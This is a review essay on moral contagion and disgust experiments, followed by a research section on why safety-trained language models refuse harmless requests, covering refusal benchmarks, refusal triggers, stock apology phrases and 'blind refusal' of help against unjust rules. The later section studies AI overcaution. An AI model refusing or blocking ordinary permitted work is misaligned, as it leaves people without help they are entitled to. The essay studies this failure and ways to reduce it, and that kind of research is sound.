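To test the reputation account, Fedotova and Rozin asked 156 students to imagine handling a freshly laundered undershirt that someone had worn for three years. The wearer was Adolf Hitler, a convicted child molester, Martin Luther King or a firefighter who had saved several lives. Some students imagined holding the shirts, and the others imagined ripping them up. Each student rated the experience with bare hands and in latex gloves, from −100 (extremely unpleasant) to +100 (extremely pleasant), on the understanding that nobody would ever find out.

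If people avoid Hitler's shirt to protect their reputation, gloves should help less when they rip it than when they hold it, because ripping it already shows what they think of him. If they fear contamination by his essence, gloves should help equally in both cases, because the essence is still in the pieces. Gloves improved the rating for holding Hitler's shirt by about 10 points and for ripping it by about 17, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the child molester's shirt, the benefit rose from about 12 points for holding to 26 for ripping, a significant increase and the opposite of what the reputation account predicts. Gloves made no reliable difference to the ratings for the two admired men's shirts.

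Fedotova and Rozin conclude that reputation is not the main cause of contagion effects. But as they acknowledge, a person who has rejected Hitler in one way may still want to reject him in another. Ripping a shirt also involves more handling than holding one, which could explain the increase. The acts were imagined, and the benefit of gloves was modest on a 200-point scale. Fedotova and Rozin never asked people whether they believed anything had passed into the shirt. They admit that the essence may be only "a convenient framework created by investigators", and that nothing is known about it except whether people feel it to be good or bad.

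### The armband experiments

Asking people to imagine privacy does not completely rule out reputation, because they may still care how they look to themselves or to an imagined audience. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla (2020), in *Reputation management as an alternative explanation for the “contagiousness” of immorality*, point out that many of the original contagion studies took place in front of an experimenter. In a 1999 study, Rozin and colleagues asked people to put on a Nazi armband in front of a video camera. The 56% who were unwilling counted as evidence of contagion, but many people would object to being filmed wearing one without believing that it could contaminate them.

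Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla therefore made people choose between touching the armband and displaying it. In their first study, 100 American adults imagined that a psychologist studying historical clothing had asked them to wear the armband. They could put it over a T-shirt sleeve, where everyone could see it, or under the sleeve against their skin. Sixty-one chose to hide it under the sleeve.

Participants also rated their reasons on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who hid the armband gave an average of 5.23 to not wanting to seem to support the Nazis or approve of what they did. Fear of contamination, or of an "evil essence" passing into them, averaged 1.07.

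Next, Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla used a real armband. They asked 90 students to come to the laboratory in sleeveless shirts and showed each into a private cubicle containing the armband and an old-looking corduroy jacket. Students could wear the armband against the skin, under the jacket, or on top of it. Some then answered questions in the cubicle, while the others had to walk through a busy laboratory to the experimenter's desk.

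In private, 8 students hid the Nazi armband against their skin and 30 displayed it. (The paper's own statistics fit 9 and 33 better than these printed counts, but about a fifth hid it either way.) With an audience, 25 of 43 hid it, nearly triple the private share. This is the best evidence in either paper because the experimenters randomly assigned people to be seen or not and recorded what they did with a real object.

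The private condition is harder to interpret. With nobody watching, about four in five students kept the armband off their skin, as the essence account predicts. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla think the students were wearing it the normal way, and those who displayed it rated convention as a more important reason than contagion. That explanation is probably right, but their choice alone isn't enough to establish it. A harmless armband would have been a useful comparison, because if students had worn it over the jacket just as often, convention would be enough to explain the result.

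A defender of the essence account could also object that everyone had to pick up the armband to put it on. If a trace of contact is enough to contaminate, wearing the armband against the skin would make things no worse, so people who believed in contagion could still choose to hide it. The low ratings for fear of contamination count against this reply, but perhaps not by much. People who recoil from a sterile cockroach tend to be embarrassed about it, so participants may not admit to fearing an evil essence.

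In their third study, Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla asked 310 American adults about a man who had worn the armband, so the participants faced no such embarrassment themselves. Each person judged one of three versions, in which he had worn it visibly over his sleeve, hidden against his skin, or hidden under a shirt but over a T-shirt, so that it never touched his skin.

| Rating of the man, from 0 to 6 | Visible, not touching skin | Hidden, touching skin | Hidden, not touching skin |
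|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral | 1.95 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Morally contaminated | 1.99 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Contaminated by a substance or evil essence | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Sympathetic to the Nazis | 1.48 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Unsurprisingly, people thought worse of a man who chose to display a Nazi armband, but we learn little from this about whether armbands contaminate. The two men who hid it make a more useful comparison, because only one of them had it against his skin. Their ratings did not differ significantly on anything. People also rated the man who displayed the armband as more contaminated, even though it had not touched his skin. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people meant "contaminated" as a metaphor, roughly that he had disgraced himself.

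The third study also bears on whether avoiding the armband is a mistake. If observers really do think worse of a person who displays a Nazi armband, someone who hides it is protecting their reputation. Refusing to wear it in public may then reflect a fairly accurate judgment about other people, unlike refusing the sterile juice, which is a false alarm.

Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people in the glove experiment may have wanted protection from something physical, because a sex offender's clothing may bring bodily fluids to mind. This explanation works less well for Hitler's laundered shirt, for which people also preferred gloves. The armband they tested is also unusual, because people wear one in order to be seen, so reputation ought to matter more for it than for an undershirt. The two papers may disagree partly because they used different objects, and Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla acknowledge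 that their results may not extend beyond the armband. The obvious next step would be to repeat their jacket experiment with a murderer's plain undershirt.

In Stavrova and colleagues' experiments, an evil artist lowered a coat's value as much by designing it as by wearing it. Neither essence nor germs easily explain this result. Concern for reputation could, because owning the coat could suggest support for the artist in either case. It is less clear why concern for reputation would make people call a broken machine immoral because its inventor was cruel, unless they were reluctant to say anything favourable about the inventor's work.

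### Contact with a wrongdoer

Moral taint can also pass to people. Ikeda et al. (2024) showed 206 Japanese adults pictures of two men side by side, either touching or standing apart, and asked them to rate one of the men, who was always ordinary. In some pictures, the other man had eaten his own dead dog or had sexual contact with a kitten. Ikeda et al. chose acts they considered abnormal but not criminal, so that participants would not be reacting to the social risk of knowing a criminal.

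Ikeda et al. expected that standing near the wrongdoer would be enough to taint an ordinary man, but people rated him as more unpleasant only if the two were touching. This supports the rule that contagion requires contact, and it is hard to reconcile with Kim and Kim's proximity effect. However, two men who are touching also look more like friends than two men standing apart. Ikeda et al. partly recognise this when they say that viewers may have seen the pair as a group. Even without the risk of knowing a criminal, there is still a risk in knowing a man who mistreats kittens.

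A wrongdoer's history can change how people see his good deeds. In *Moral contamination* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023), people read about a man named Leonard who runs into a burning building "without thinking and completely on impulse" to rescue a child's kitten. They rated the morality of the rescue 6.2 out of 7 when they knew nothing else about him, and 5.4 when they learned that he had raped and assaulted seven women. A larger replication found a smaller gap, 5.2 versus 4.7.

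Protzko and Schooler checked whether people suspected the rapist of a selfish motive. In a further experiment, 84% of those who read about him said he had no other reason for going in, and the gap remained after the researchers left out everyone who disagreed.

Their largest test of whether the degree of immorality matters randomly assigned 1,512 people to one of 24 stories about a man called Matt. Participants either knew nothing about Matt or were told that he talks in the theatre, makes a rude gesture behind people's backs, sells drugs to adults, left his spouse for losing a job, or is a serial rapist. Matt then gave a homeless man a penny, held a door for an elderly woman, chased a purse snatcher, or pulled a child out of the path of a car. For the first three deeds, Matt received less credit the worse his history was, although talking in the theatre made no difference. No history significantly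 reduced the credit for saving the child, but the average rating there was above 6.2 out of 7 in every group, which left little room for differences.

Protzko and Schooler call this a dose–response relationship. They also argue that essence theories don't fit, since these are about something physical passing between objects. The dose–response relationship is in tension with dose insensitivity, but less directly than the shared word "dose" suggests. In the pencil and cockroach studies, the dose is the amount of contact with one source, while in the Matt stories it is how bad the source is. A person could consistently think that one touch from a murderer is as bad as ten and worse than one from a shoplifter. To find a real contradiction, researchers would need to vary how often or how recently Matt had done the same bad thing.

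The results match the literature on contagion in one respect: badness spreads more readily than goodness. When Leonard shoved a child and broke the child's arm, people thought the act was equally immoral whether he was a rapist, a volunteer at a homeless shelter or a stranger. The effects of a bad history were small outside the extreme cases. In a final study of about 1,500 people, learning that someone had divorced a spouse who lost a job lowered the rating for catching a purse snatcher from 6.28 to 6.08.

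Reputation may play a part here too. Calling a rapist's deed "extremely morally good" is uncomfortable, even in an anonymous survey. To address a related problem, Protzko and Schooler gave people a space for comments where they could condemn the man separately, but this did not change the result. In many of the comments, people wrote that his past and his good deed were unrelated and should not affect each other. So at least some people recognised this principle, even though the average ratings were inconsistent with it.

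### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

The essence account has usually been paired with Rozin's view that moral disgust grew out of core disgust. But Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla's participants reported strong disgust at the Nazis and little worry about contamination, which suggests that moral disgust may lack a central feature of core disgust.

In *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, Inbar and Pizarro separate three easily confused claims about disgust: that people feel it as a result of judging something wrong, that it makes wrong acts seem worse, and that it can turn something nobody considered a moral matter, such as smoking, into one. They find the least support for the third.

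Inbar and Pizarro's own explanation is that disgust belongs to a "behavioral immune system", reactions that evolved to keep people away from infection before anyone knew about germs. Such a system has to rely on rough cues, such as an unusual appearance or unfamiliar habits involving food and sex, so it also responds to many people who pose no risk. They cite a study in which people who worried more about infection had more negative attitudes to obese people, and another in which news stories about contagious disease strengthened negative associations with disabled people.

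If they are right, disgust should mostly concern wrongs that involve food, sex or unfamiliar groups. Most of the examples researchers had used do involve food or sex, including incest, eating the family dog and growing a steak from human muscle cells. Some evidence for a broader moral disgust is confounded with physical disgust. One brain-imaging study of moral indignation included a story about taking your mother to a restaurant where she sees a dead cockroach in the soap dish. Unfair offers in a bargaining game are an exception. People reported disgust, and showed it on their faces, when another player (in fact a computer) proposed to keep $9 out of $10. Inbar and Pizarro speculate that this may be because people treat cheats as outsiders.

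*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* reaches a similar conclusion from two small studies. Anger was most strongly associated with immorality, while people linked disgust mainly to signs of possible infection, even when the act was admirable, such as a nurse changing a patient's soiled sheets. The link between immorality and disgust largely disappeared once the researchers separated immorality from exposure to pathogens.

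On this view, a simple rule that overgeneralizes explains prejudice against people who look ill better than it explains reluctance to wear a Nazi armband, because the armband carries no sign of infection and has nothing to do with food or sex.

Many psychologists have made the stronger claim that a feeling of disgust from an unrelated source makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. If a bad smell could make stealing a library book seem worse, it would show that people partly judge how wrong something is by a bodily feeling. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments that had tested this and found an average effect of d = 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers seemed to have published positive results more readily than negative ones, and after correcting for this Landy and Goodwin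 estimated an effect of −0.01, essentially zero. They regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had confounds that could have inflated it.

Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have the strongest effect in that analysis. In the best-known taste experiment, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, sweet punch or water and then judged six stories, including one about a man who eats his dead dog and another about a politician who takes bribes. Those who drank the tonic were much harsher, with an effect above one standard deviation. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports 11 repeats of this experiment with a total of 1,137 people. The effects were much smaller and some went in the opposite direction. In one analysis, people who drank the tonic judged more harshly than those who drank water, but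 not more harshly than those who drank punch. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that there is little or no support for the original claim.

Corradi, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *Age and moral disgust*, found no overall effect on 235 adults when a disgusting picture appeared before each story. This is weaker evidence than some other failures to find an effect, because the picture was on the screen for only 16 milliseconds, and even a person very susceptible to disgust might hardly notice it. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* reports an experiment in which people made the harshest judgments when they were uncomfortable rather than disgusted, which suggests that any unpleasant state might make judgments harsher.

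The link between disgust and morality is more dependable in comparisons between people. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) combined 512 estimates from 72,443 people and found that more easily disgusted people also judge wrongdoing more harshly (r = 0.23). Corradi and colleagues found the same tendency among their participants. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in harshness and does not show that disgust causes the harshness. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts harsh moral judgments, and that easily disgusted people are more extreme in judgments unrelated to morality, so they may just react strongly in general.

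### Purity or harm?

Psychologists who see disgust as a moral emotion often connect it to "purity", a supposed moral concern separate from harm and fairness. The idea became popular partly because of research by the cultural anthropologist Richard Shweder, who found that Brahmin Indians condemned a son for eating chicken soon after his father's death, while people in Chicago did not. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists later argued that humans have a distinct mental system for purity, which began as a defence against poison and corpses and is closely tied to disgust.

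In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed the research and found about nine meanings of purity, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Researchers had counted sex between siblings, selling your soul, pouring urine over yourself and deliberately wearing clothes that don't match as purity violations. Gray and colleagues argue that these acts share only the absence of obvious harm to another person. If purity is just a label for acts like these, it can't be a single psychological mechanism with a special link to disgust.

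They accept that purity is important in how people talk about morality, but propose that people condemn these acts because they see some harm in them, even if an outsider doesn't. The Brahmins who condemned the son believed that eating chicken would stop his father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Perceived harm may well be the best explanation of that case, but it requires a very broad definition of "harm". If harm to a soul or to the natural order counts, nearly any disapproval can be explained by harm, and the concept may become as vague as purity.

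Experiments can reduce this problem by varying harm and disgust separately. Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), a group that also included Kurt Gray, did this with 196 American adults in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*. Everyone read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded community festival while ill. In some versions a doctor has told Jordan that the illness is extremely contagious, and in others that it poses no risk to anyone. Jordan either looks completely normal or is covered in boils and rashes, some of them oozing.

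People then rated how far they saw Jordan's behaviour as a moral issue. Whether the illness was contagious explained about 34% of the variation in ratings, while the boils explained about 0.2%, which was not statistically significant. Yet in a pilot study, the boils had made people find Jordan's behaviour much more disgusting, despite the doctor's assurance. So disgust followed the visible cue, but moral ratings followed the information about actual danger, which is close to the opposite of what a simple cue-based rule for morality would produce.

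Pratt and colleagues next tested sleeping pills, which few people regard as a moral matter. They had 282 adults read that Jordan had started or stopped taking them, and then that doing so causes or prevents 2,000 traffic deaths a year. The average moral rating rose only from 1.49 to 1.70 out of 5, and the rise was similar whether the story was about causing or preventing deaths. A single paragraph may not be enough to moralize something people feel neutral about, or people may have been responding to any mention of deaths.

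In the festival experiment, a doctor also stated the risk plainly, which made it easy for people to separate danger from appearance, but no doctor can certify that a murderer's sweater is free of evil. The participants rated a stranger's conduct from a distance. They might have given the same calm answers about Jordan and still moved away from the boils if they had met Jordan at the festival.

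## How does safety training lead a model to refuse harmless requests?

In safety training, a language model receives harmful requests paired with refusals, and nothing like the doctor's statement about Jordan's illness. Each pair makes the model more likely to refuse other requests that resemble the harmful one, even if the resemblance is unrelated to the harm.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

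After XSTest, Justin Cui and colleagues used language models to produce OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are safe. Among the 32 models they tested, those that refused harmful requests more reliably also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) gives the rank correlation as 0.89.

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such correlation across 21 open models. The choice of models may explain the difference. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that the 32 models came from only eight families. Models from one family may differ mainly in how much safety training they received, and safety training raises both kinds of refusal together.

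These benchmarks now provide little information about the newest models. Anyone can train a model on XSTest's questions, and Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that the classic over-refusal tests were close to saturated by August 2026.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also show low refusal rates on everyday topics. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives the refusal rates Anthropic measured on harmless requests about sensitive subjects: 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's few false refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

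Computer security is harder because the same knowledge often helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards it has in normal use. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

The rates can be much higher when a separate classifier screens the traffic. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed this happening in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers triggered the classifiers more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of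 its tasks, mostly science questions, and that Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic wrote in September that Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's had at launch but still triggered more readily than Opus 5's.

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on biology prompts, using 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the task the same, such as designing a small protein that binds tightly to a target, and changes only the target. In one set, the target is a human protein, then a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a higher rate did not mean a model was better at refusing the dangerous versions while answering the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this and ranked only seventh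 for how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions on the same measure, with no improvement in detecting the dangerous prompts.

Weidener and colleagues doubt that the models themselves produced most of Anthropic's refusals. They classified 99.8% of these refusals under one reason, safety policy. Rewording the background instructions changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for other developers' models. That pattern looks more like a filter in front of the model than a decision by the model. Small open models are better evidence about training, because researchers can train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results.

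### What a model learns from a refusal

Zhiyu Xue and colleagues, who define refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective with a weight that sets the balance between refusals and helpful answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{i} \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{j} \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ is the refusal the developers want. $x_b$ is a harmless request, $y_a$ is a helpful answer, and $\ell$ is the loss for one pair. At $\alpha = 1$ the training uses only refusals, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ the answers have four times the weight of the refusals.

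One of the training requests asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. The break-in and theft are the reason for the refusal, but the request also opens with "Explain the steps" and mentions a filing cabinet, documents and an office. Training links the refusal to the whole request, so the model can learn to associate refusal partly with these harmless parts.

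To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. The filing cabinet request became a request for the steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then moved each one further from the original in three steps. It first reworded the request, then could drop one detail, and finally could drop any details. By the last step, the filing cabinet request had become a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

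Researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 that others had modified to refuse very little, and measured how often it refused harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before safety training | After training on refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | After training with answers mixed in ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
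| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim left | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is better evidence than the 100% refusal rate, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything and get the same score. In the last column, the model also trained on helpful answers, and its refusals still fell steadily as the wording moved away from the training text. A second experiment gave a similar result with Llama 2, whose training put a short friendly opening before each refusal. With helpful answers mixed in, it refused 66.9% of the closest requests and 31.7% of the most distant.

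A request for legal access to a cabinet is harmless on its face, and the rewritten version even includes the word "legally". Refusing it is a little like people's reluctance to eat food truthfully labelled "not poison", although nobody has tested whether the two share anything beyond the outcome. The steady decline also resembles the chain of pencils, though the steps there were physical touches rather than changes in wording.

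Refusal triggers are probably not the whole explanation, however. After training with about 22,000 ordinary requests and answers from a public collection called Alpaca, the same Llama model refused 57.2% of a set of everyday prompts and 95.8% of school maths problems. A maths problem about apples has little in common with a request to steal documents. Xue and colleagues' definition covers even these refusals, because it counts general phrases such as "Can you help me" as possible triggers. But if such phrases are triggers, almost every request contains one, and the model has in effect learned to refuse in general.

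Lu and colleagues saw a milder form of this tendency. They trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on a mix that was about 5% refusals and tracked the probability that it would refuse to describe how a hurricane forms. The probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the model still answered ordinary requests well.

### Why lookalikes rise together

Lu and colleagues explain the spread with a result about how training on one example changes a model's reply to another:

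$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Training a model to refuse request $x$ also raises the probability that it will refuse another request $x'$, roughly in proportion to their similarity, $K(x', x)$. Two requests are similar in this sense if the parameter changes that alter the reply to one also alter the reply to the other, which need not match a person's idea of similarity. Most readers would consider "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" and "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" very different questions, but $K$ may be large for them.

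They estimated $K$ for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between the harmful requests and the lookalikes was high before safety training and stayed high throughout. On this account, safety training spreads refusals along similarities the model had already learned in its first training on ordinary text. That would explain why refusals of harmful requests and of lookalikes rise together within a single model.

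The number of requests is small, and the calculation is an approximation that covers only the first piece of the reply. Lu and colleagues justify using only the first piece by citing earlier work in which it largely determined whether the model refused. The account can still be tested, because it predicts that refusals should spread less if the similarity is reduced first.

Contrastive refinement is a stage added before ordinary safety training. It trains the model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones that resemble them at a middle layer of the network, while the later layers stay fixed. The training data were 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest. On 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that the model had not trained on, the share that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of its replies to harmful requests that were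 safe fell from 95% to 94%. For a Llama 3 model, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 59% to 85%, and the share of safe replies fell from 93% to 91%.

Lu and colleagues also tried the simpler method of adding the XSTest lookalikes, with helpful answers, to the safety training itself. This raised the Qwen model's share only to 53% and left the Llama model's at 59%. The order of training therefore seems to matter, as well as the choice of examples.

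Contrastive refinement lowered the Llama model's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and on another from 56% to 51%. Lu and colleagues say their method does nothing to protect what the model already knows, so some loss was to be expected.

### Choosing better harmless examples

If refusals spread to requests similar to the harmful ones in training, the harmless training examples should be similar to them too. Xue and colleagues therefore replaced the 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests made from the refusal triggers. The Llama 3 model's refusal rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2% on the harmless but difficult OR-Bench prompts, from 57.2% to 21.1% on everyday prompts, and from 95.8% to 1.0% on maths problems.

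Harmful requests also got through more often. On SorryBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, the share that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. It had been 85.7% before safety training, so the model kept most of its protection. With reinforcement learning instead of imitation of sample replies, the share rose more, from 8.2% to 25.3%.

Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals of harmless requests below the level before safety training, but most of their results do not support this. The Llama model refused 16.8% of the difficult OR-Bench prompts before safety training and 59.2% with their method. They also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal worded differently would count as an answer. The reported refusal rates may therefore be too low for both harmless and harmful requests.

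How often a model refuses harmless requests depends a good deal on how closely the harmless training examples match the harmful ones. Training on the more distant rewrites instead raised refusals of everyday prompts from 21.1% to between 54% and 61%, and lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded on SorryBench from 8.0% to about 4%. Harmless examples close to the harmful ones probably teach the model where to stop refusing, but they also make it a little less reliable at refusing harmful requests.

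In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) approached the same problem from the point of view of a company that wants a narrow rule. For example, a civics tutor should refuse to write propaganda about an election but still answer factual questions about it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, another small open model from Alibaba, to refuse harmful political requests.

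Training the model on refusals alone, all of them to political requests, raised its refusal of such requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also cut unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised refusals of XSTest's safe questions from 2% to 74%. Both effects extended far beyond politics. Shared words can explain little of this, because stopping a Python program has nothing to do with propaganda. A general tendency to refuse, or a similarity between alarming requests of all kinds, would explain it better.

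To make the rule more precise, the researchers produced pairs of requests on the same political topic, a harmful one that the model should refuse and a harmless one that it should answer. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to training cut refusals on new harmless requests of this kind from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the matching harmful requests fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. For the harmless examples, the training kept the model's replies close to those of an unmodified copy instead of rewarding one fixed answer, which is a sensible way to stop the model from drifting towards refusal.

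Using the model's own answers in the harmless training examples, instead of answers from an outside collection, also cut refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest increase in unsafe replies.

These results cover one topic and come mostly from one model, and the same generator produced both the training and test pairs. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that where to draw the line between persuasion and information is partly a political choice. A company that drew it elsewhere would count different refusals as mistakes.

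### The stock apology

The remedies described so far change which requests the model is trained on, but Kim and Kim changed the refusals. Most refusals in training data begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim separated the two parts and trained copies of the same models on different combinations, with 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones in each case.

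With both the phrase and the reason, Llama 3.1 properly answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions. With the phrase alone it answered 48%, and with the reason alone 71%. On one benchmark, it complied with 2% or 3% of harmful requests throughout. On another, its compliance rose from 2% with both parts to 6% with only the reason. Results for Mistral were similar.

The content of the reasons also mattered. A model trained with reasons that named the requested act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", answered 80% of the safe questions, while a model trained with reasons that referred only to "this kind of behavior" answered 66%.

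Models probably learn to refuse harmless requests because of how the refusals in their training begin. If every refusal opens with the same words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a request looks suspicious, and that opening then commits it to refusing. If each refusal opens by naming the particular danger, the model has to use the content of the request to predict the first words. Moving the stock phrase from the beginning of the refusal to the end raised the share of safe questions answered from 39% to 60%, which fits this explanation.

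Kim and Kim also tested a phrase with nothing negative in it, putting "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every reason. The model then answered 44% of the safe questions, almost as few as with the apology. So the damage came less from words of refusal than from opening every response to a harmful request the same way. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the share to 55%, but the model still did worse than with no refusal phrase.

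They also tried to attach refusal to the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot" by training five versions of the model. In each version, the stock phrase appeared only in refusals of requests containing one of the five words, about 51 requests out of 256. They then asked each version 50 harmless questions for every word.

| Harmless questions containing | Answered after training with no stock phrases | Answered after stock phrases for that word | Answered after stock phrases for another word |
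|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every word, the version with stock phrases attached to that word answered the fewest questions. This is good evidence that a fixed refusal can become tied to a word that appears alongside it. But with 50 questions per word, the gap for "kill" is only two to five questions. The share of questions about money that were answered fell to 42% even when the stock phrases were attached to a different word, so only the further six-point drop is specific to "money".

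Removing the stock phrase did not make the model easier to trick. On four benchmarks of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around safety training, the Llama model trained only on reasons gave harmful help 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the version trained on both the phrase and the reason.

The table lists the four remedies, but each study used its own tests, so the results do not show which remedy is best.

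| Study | Change to training | Model | Harmless requests not answered, before and after | Harmful requests not stopped, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Harmless examples made from refusal triggers | Llama 3, modified | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Separate lookalikes from harmful requests first | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues | Harmless halves of matched pairs | Qwen3-8B | 32.9% → 4.2% | 8.1% → 12.3% |
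| Kim and Kim | Reasons without stock phrases | Llama 3.1 8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |

Every remedy let a few more harmful requests through, but each reduced false refusals by several times as much. A remedy can sometimes improve both. On the smallest Qwen model that Lu and colleagues tested, contrastive refinement raised answers to the OR-Bench prompts from 72% to 83% and safe replies to harmful requests from 72% to 81%. That model had more room to improve than the larger ones because its ordinary safety training had worked less well.

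All of these studies briefly retrained small open models on little data, and some of the resulting models refused far more harmless requests than any model a company would release. The studies provide good evidence that training on refusals can cause over-refusal, and good evidence about which details of the training make it worse. They provide weaker evidence about how much of the remaining over-refusal in a model such as Opus 5.5 has the same cause.

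### Refusing to help break bad rules

A tenant who asks how to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families really does want to break a rule, not just ask something that sounds bad. Whether a model should help depends on whether the rule deserves any respect. Pattison and colleagues tested models on requests like this and call the usual response "blind refusal."

In one study, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, employers, landlords, schools and religious groups. In some cases the authority had no right to make the rule. In others the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Control cases had fair rules, which a model should not help anyone evade. An automated check removed cases unless a reasonable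 person would immediately agree that the rule was unjust.

Pattison and colleagues gave the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, and GPT-5.4 sorted the replies. The models gave usable advice in only 24.6% of the cases with a bad rule, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so the quality of the rule made some difference.

The paper describes the other 75.4% as refusals, which is a little misleading. Many of these replies offered sympathy, general information or a suggestion to use legal channels, but counted as refusals because they didn't help with what the user had asked to do. A person might well reply to a stranger the same way, since the request gives only one side of the story and making a formal complaint before breaking a lease is often good advice.

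Some of the requests also called for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. An automated check put 57.4% of the bad-rule cases in this group. In the rest, models still gave no usable help 59.6% of the time. The difference between bad and fair rules was 33 percentage points in these less risky cases, against 9 in the risky ones. The models therefore responded more to a rule's fairness when the request carried less risk, which suggests that fairness had some influence on their refusals.

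Grok 4 helped in 58.0% of the bad-rule cases, while the versions of GPT-5.4 helped in between 7.7% and 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped in 33.5% of the controls, so it was more permissive in general and not much better at telling good rules from bad.

In 57.5% of the bad-rule cases, the reply discussed whether the rule was legitimate, but many of those replies still didn't help. Pattison and colleagues take this as a sign that something overrides the models' moral reasoning. The true share is probably lower, because GPT-5.4 counted a reply as discussing the rule more readily than human reviewers did. A model can also discuss a rule's legitimacy without concluding that the rule is unjust, and even if it does conclude that, it could still refuse because of the consequences for the user. GPT-5.4 judged that about 70% of the unhelpful replies mentioned some harm apart from breaking the rule, such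 as legal trouble, though Pattison and colleagues think this figure is too high.

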